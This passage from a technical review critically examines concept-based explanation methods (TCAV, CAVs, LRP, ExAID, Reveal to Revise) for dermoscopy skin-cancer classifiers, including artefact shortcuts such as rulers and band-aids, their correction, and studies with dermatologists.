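The general concept "pigment network" was not significant in one experiment with derm7pt. This is unsurprising because the concept combines 335 typical networks with 216 atypical ones, and the two types point to different diagnoses. Lucieri and colleagues found it notable that streaks in general counted more towards melanoma than regular streaks did. The mix of examples is enough to explain this, since 237 of the 333 images with streaks show irregular ones.

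The results for seborrheic keratosis were less expected. On derm7pt, most concepts shifted the score in the same direction as for melanoma, so signs of cancer such as the veil also raised the score for this harmless growth. The main exception was "pigment network", which lowered it. Lucieri and colleagues point out that these growths can contain network-like structures, dots and blue-grey areas, and suggest that the neural network may treat such structures as an atypical pigment network.

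On PH2, they report that the concept "typical network" had a low influence on seborrheic keratosis and all other concepts had a high one. Taken literally, this means that both symmetry and asymmetry had a high influence, which would be hard to reconcile if the two CAVs represented the concepts they are named after.

As a further check, the researchers sorted test images by how far they lay in the direction of a CAV. They show the first five and last five images for three concepts, and judge that the concept is clearly visible in the first group and almost absent from the second. The evidence would have been stronger if dermatologists who didn't know the order had rated all the images.

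### Agreement with doctors' criteria

Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the network uses disease-related concepts correctly. The agreement has some value, because if the veil had lowered the score for melanoma, for example, that would have been a reason to distrust either the network or the CAV.

But the same pattern could arise in a network that ignores these features. All the concept images show melanomas or naevi, and a veil is far more common in melanomas. The images with a veil therefore also differ from the others in other features that distinguish melanomas, such as size. A CAV trained on them will point partly from naevi towards melanomas, so moving in that direction should raise the score for melanoma even if the network ignores veils. Similarly, the CAV for "green" also contained information about the orientation of the coloured bars.

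The random CAVs can't rule out that the diagnosis, rather than the veil, explains the high "veil" score for melanoma, because random labels are unrelated to the diagnosis. One could test this by training the "veil" CAV only on melanomas, some with a veil and some without. If the score for melanoma stayed high, the diagnosis could no longer explain it.

This problem would also explain the results for seborrheic keratosis. None of the concept images showed that condition, so a CAV might mostly represent "unlike a naevus" and raise the scores for both other diagnoses. The explanation by Lucieri and colleagues is also possible, and the published scores aren't enough to choose between the two.

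Multiple testing is a smaller concern. The derm7pt experiments tested 33 combinations of 11 concepts and three diagnoses at the 5% significance level. If no concept mattered, one or two combinations would still appear significant by chance. Almost all were significant, so chance can't account for the overall pattern.

### ExAID

The scores in the 2020 study apply to whole diagnoses, but a doctor needs to understand the prediction for one patient. Some of the same researchers developed ExAID for this purpose (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2022). According to the survey *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023), one part of ExAID uses CAVs to identify concepts in the image, a second shows where they are, and a third writes a short explanation. The explanation lists the evidence for each concept as absent, moderate or strong.

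The second part produces concept localization maps. *Translating theory into practice*, a 2023 study of the privacy implications of concept-based explanations, describes two ways of making them. One applies a saliency method to the concept instead of the diagnosis. The other blurs small patches of the image one at a time and records the effect on the concept. The study averages 100 CAVs to get one direction for each concept.

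A map for "atypical network" is more informative than a map for "melanoma" because the concept has a dermatological meaning. But the model's diagnosis may not depend on that concept, whether the doctor sees a map or a phrase such as "strong evidence of a veil".

The German research centre DFKI developed ExAID with support from two university dermatology departments. According to DFKI's project page, ExAID has a diagnostic mode for clinical practice and an educational mode in which users can analyse a dataset or a model as a whole. The educational mode may be safer, since an error in one explanation doesn't immediately affect a patient.

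### The same concepts in another network

Nicolson and colleagues list the 2020 study among those that could have benefited from checking for disagreement between layers, entangled concepts and dependence on location. They ran these checks on a ResNet-50 they had trained to detect melanoma in images from ISIC 2019, a large public collection. The model's AUC was 0.91.

They used 12 medical concepts from derm7pt and labelled three possible artefacts themselves: rulers, black corners and black borders. For each concept they trained 30 CAVs with 70 examples. The accuracy of the classifiers depended heavily on the counterexamples:

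| Concepts | Counterexamples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Random skin images | 50–65% |
| Medical | Images labelled as lacking the feature | 60–75% |
| Artefacts | Random skin images | 80–90% |

Irregular and atypical features had high TCAV scores for melanoma, many scores were similar from layer to layer, and the choice of counterexamples made little difference. But some of the scores came from CAVs that detected their concept hardly better than chance. If a CAV barely detects irregular streaks, its score is weak evidence of how the network uses them, even if the score looks sensible.

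The CAVs for regular and irregular versions of a feature should point in different directions, but in the more accurate set they were often more similar to each other than to those of any other concept. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones and zero or less with all the others. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both used the same counterexamples. They conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can produce meaningful TCAV scores.

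This shows that agreement with medical teaching is not enough to validate a CAV. It doesn't prove that the 2020 results are wrong, because the network, layer and counterexamples were different. The correlation between features and diagnosis may explain the results of both studies, although Nicolson and colleagues did not test this.

The CAVs for artefacts were accurate, but their scores were inconclusive. The evidence that the network responded to black corners was weak. For rulers, the score was above the neutral value in one layer and below it in another, although the two CAVs' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

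The maps of the CAVs' location helped to find a fault in the example images by showing that the CAV for black borders depended mainly on the top of the image. Nicolson and colleagues therefore flipped some of the examples and retrained the CAVs. All three artefact CAVs became more accurate, and their scores were significant in more layers.

### Finding and removing artefacts

Relying on artefacts can raise a network's accuracy on the collection it was trained on and lower it in other clinics. For instance, if most lesions with a ruler beside them are melanomas, a network can learn that rulers indicate cancer. Looking for such shortcuts is a more promising use of these methods than confirming that a network uses medical criteria, because a band-aid or a ruler is easy to recognise and researchers can test its effect by adding it to other images.

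In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) combined LRP with CAVs. They trained three networks on ISIC 2019 and looked for artefacts in two ways. Spectral Relevance Analysis groups images whose LRP relevances are similar, so images with the same shortcut may form a separate cluster. Concept relevance propagation shows what individual channels respond to. They found that the networks used band-aids, rulers and ink marks on the skin.

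Neither search is sufficient alone. In a parallel experiment on hand X-rays, concept relevance propagation revealed, but the clusters did not, that a network estimated children's ages partly from the letter "L" marking the left hand. The letter looks larger on younger children's images because the images are scaled to make all hands a similar size.

Pahde and colleagues find the artefact's exact position by training a CAV for it and starting LRP from the layer where the CAV lies. Each unit's initial relevance is its activation multiplied by its entry in the CAV. If the activations are (3, 1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), the relevances are 1.8 and 0.8. Their sum, 2.6, is the concept classifier's output before its constant is added. LRP then passes this score back to the pixels, producing a heatmap that shows where the classifier detected the band-aid. Software can cut out that area and paste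 it into other images.

#### Correcting the network

Pahde and colleagues compared several corrections, each with at most ten further rounds of training on the last layers. Right for the Right Reason (RRR) penalises large gradients in the area of the artefact during training. a-ClArC adds the artefact's CAV to the activations of all images during training, so that the artefact no longer helps to distinguish them. p-ClArC needs no training and suppresses the CAV's direction when the network makes a prediction.

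RRR gave the most consistent results. The table compares networks without and with it:

| Network | Share of relevance on band-aids | Accuracy with band-aids pasted in | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 45.5% → 14.3% | 71.5% → 74.4% | 80.1% → 78.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 33.1% → 30.3% | 76.8% → 77.1% | 83.3% → 83.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 45.6% → 34.5% | 80.1% → 80.1% | 85.4% → 84.6% |

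The gains in accuracy are small, and VGG-16 lost about two points on the original images. A pasted band-aid can cover part of the lesion, so shortcuts may not explain all of the remaining gap between the two accuracies.

The researchers also created an artefact by writing the same words on some training images of one class. In this test, changes in relevance did not match changes in accuracy. With RRR, the words' share of relevance in VGG-16 fell from 76.3% to 12.0%, but accuracy on images with the words added rose only from 19.1% to 32.4%. With a-ClArC, the words' share in EfficientNet-B0 rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%, but accuracy rose from 30.2% to 79.4%.

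A cleaner heatmap is poor evidence that a correction has worked, because RRR trains the network to have a small gradient at the artefact, and related heatmaps are expected to improve as a result. Accuracy on altered images is a better measure because it reflects changes in the network's answers.

Real collections often have several artefacts, so Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG-16 for ink marks, band-aids and rulers in turn, keeping the earlier penalties in place:

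| Artefact | Share of relevance, before → after all three corrections | Accuracy with the artefact pasted in |
|---|---|---|
| Ink marks | 18.4% → 14.6% | 71.8% → 72.4% |
| Band-aids | 45.5% → 15.7% | 71.5% → 74.5% |
| Rulers | 24.2% → 8.5% | 68.7% → 71.8% |

Accuracy on the original images fell only slightly, from 80.1% to 79.9%. Correcting for ink marks alone also reduced the relevance of the other two artefacts, perhaps because the network represents all three with some of the same units.

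### Comparing explanations of the same image

One proposed safeguard is to compare several explanations and warn the doctor when they disagree. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) tests this on 40 images from PH2 with AlexNet. It compares Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients, and TCAV with a version of SHAP that assigns importance to concepts instead of pixels.

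The area that both methods' heatmaps highlighted, divided by the area that at least one of them highlighted, averaged 0.13. Two unrelated heatmaps that each highlighted a random 23% of the image would overlap by about this much. The cosine similarity between the two lists of concept scores averaged 0.70.

The two measures aren't comparable, though Hagiwara and colleagues interpret this result as better agreement between the concept methods. Cosine similarity can be high for unrelated lists of positive numbers. For two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, it is about 0.75. The average also doesn't show how much the similarity varied between images. The standard deviation was 0.39 (a variance of 0.15), and some images had a similarity below 0.50.

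The two concept methods are not independent, because the researchers projected the SHAP results onto the concept space that TCAV used. If the direction for "veil" really represented lesion size, the methods could agree on its importance and both be wrong about veils.

Their proposed warning would also need a different threshold for heatmaps. They count agreement of 0.4 or less as low. Their example is an atypical naevus that the network confidently classified as melanoma. The heatmaps' agreement was 0.363, so the system would prompt the doctor to look again. But agreement averaged only 0.13 across the test images, with a variance of 0.01, so most images would trigger the warning and doctors would probably learn to ignore it. To be useful, the warning would have to appear more often when the network is wrong than when it is right.

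### How common these methods are

Few skin-cancer studies use LRP or CAVs. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024) reviews 26 papers from 2019 to 2024 that used explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen gave explanations based on images, and eight gave explanations in words that dermatologists use. Grad-CAM was the most common image-based method (seven papers). The 26 papers include the 2020 TCAV study and ExAID, but the review doesn't mention LRP.

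These counts are probably too low for methods that computer scientists use, because the review searched only PubMed and ScienceDirect. The review doesn't include *Reveal to Revise*, for example. Still, Grad-CAM's popularity makes sense because it works on most image networks without special rules or labelled concepts.

Several recent projects build the concepts into the model instead of looking for them afterwards. The 2025 study *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* describes a system that first predicts features such as symmetry and an atypical pigment network, then bases its diagnosis on them. If a predicted feature doesn't fit the diagnosis, the doctor can re-examine the lesion. In *An inherently interpretable deep learning model for local explanations using visual concepts*, Ullah, Zia and colleagues (2024) extract concepts with Kim and colleagues'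 technique, have a person select the relevant ones, and train a purpose-built network with them. The network reached an accuracy of 93.6% on ISIC 2016 and 90.3% on ISIC 2017. Models with built-in concepts can still predict those concepts wrongly.

### Studies with dermatologists

The largest of the studies with doctors described here also used a model with built-in concepts. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 14 dermatologists labelled features in 3,611 images, and researchers trained a network to predict these features. The system diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two features that indicate it. Its explanation named the features and outlined the regions where it found them.

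In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and naevi in three phases: first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the explanation. According to Allen and colleagues' summary, the system's diagnosis made the clinicians more accurate, but adding the explanation did not improve their accuracy further. The explanation did increase their confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system.

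Greater trust without greater accuracy helps if doctors had been ignoring correct advice, but it is harmful if they also trust wrong advice more. The explanations came in the last phase, so growing familiarity with the system may account for part of the increase in trust.

Smaller studies used other explanation methods, and none tested LRP or TCAV. The two dermatologists in the study by Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues preferred Grad-CAM and a close variant, Grad-CAM++, to the other three methods.

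In *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021), Metta, Beretta and colleagues showed experts, beginners and lay people artificial images of lesions, some of which the network would classify the same way as the patient's and some differently. In their survey, these images increased trust and confidence in the system. For *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025), three dermatologists rated reports that a language model wrote from concepts detected by CLIP, a network that relates images to text. The dermatologists praised the system's interpretability, but such ratings don't show whether the reports match what the classifier computed.

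There is stronger evidence that AI helps dermatologists than that explanations help them. In the review by Allen and colleagues, all nine studies that compared dermatologists with and without AI found that AI improved their accuracy. In the only one that followed real patients as they came to the clinic, doctors who took the AI's results into account removed 19.2% fewer harmless naevi.

The study with 116 clinicians used features from the same vocabulary as the concepts in the TCAV studies, but its results don't apply to TCAV scores. The clinicians saw the features of each individual lesion, whereas a TCAV score is the same for every patient with a given diagnosis. To help with a single patient, a system would have to report the concept sensitivities for that patient's image, and researchers would first have to show that its CAVs represent the features they are named after.
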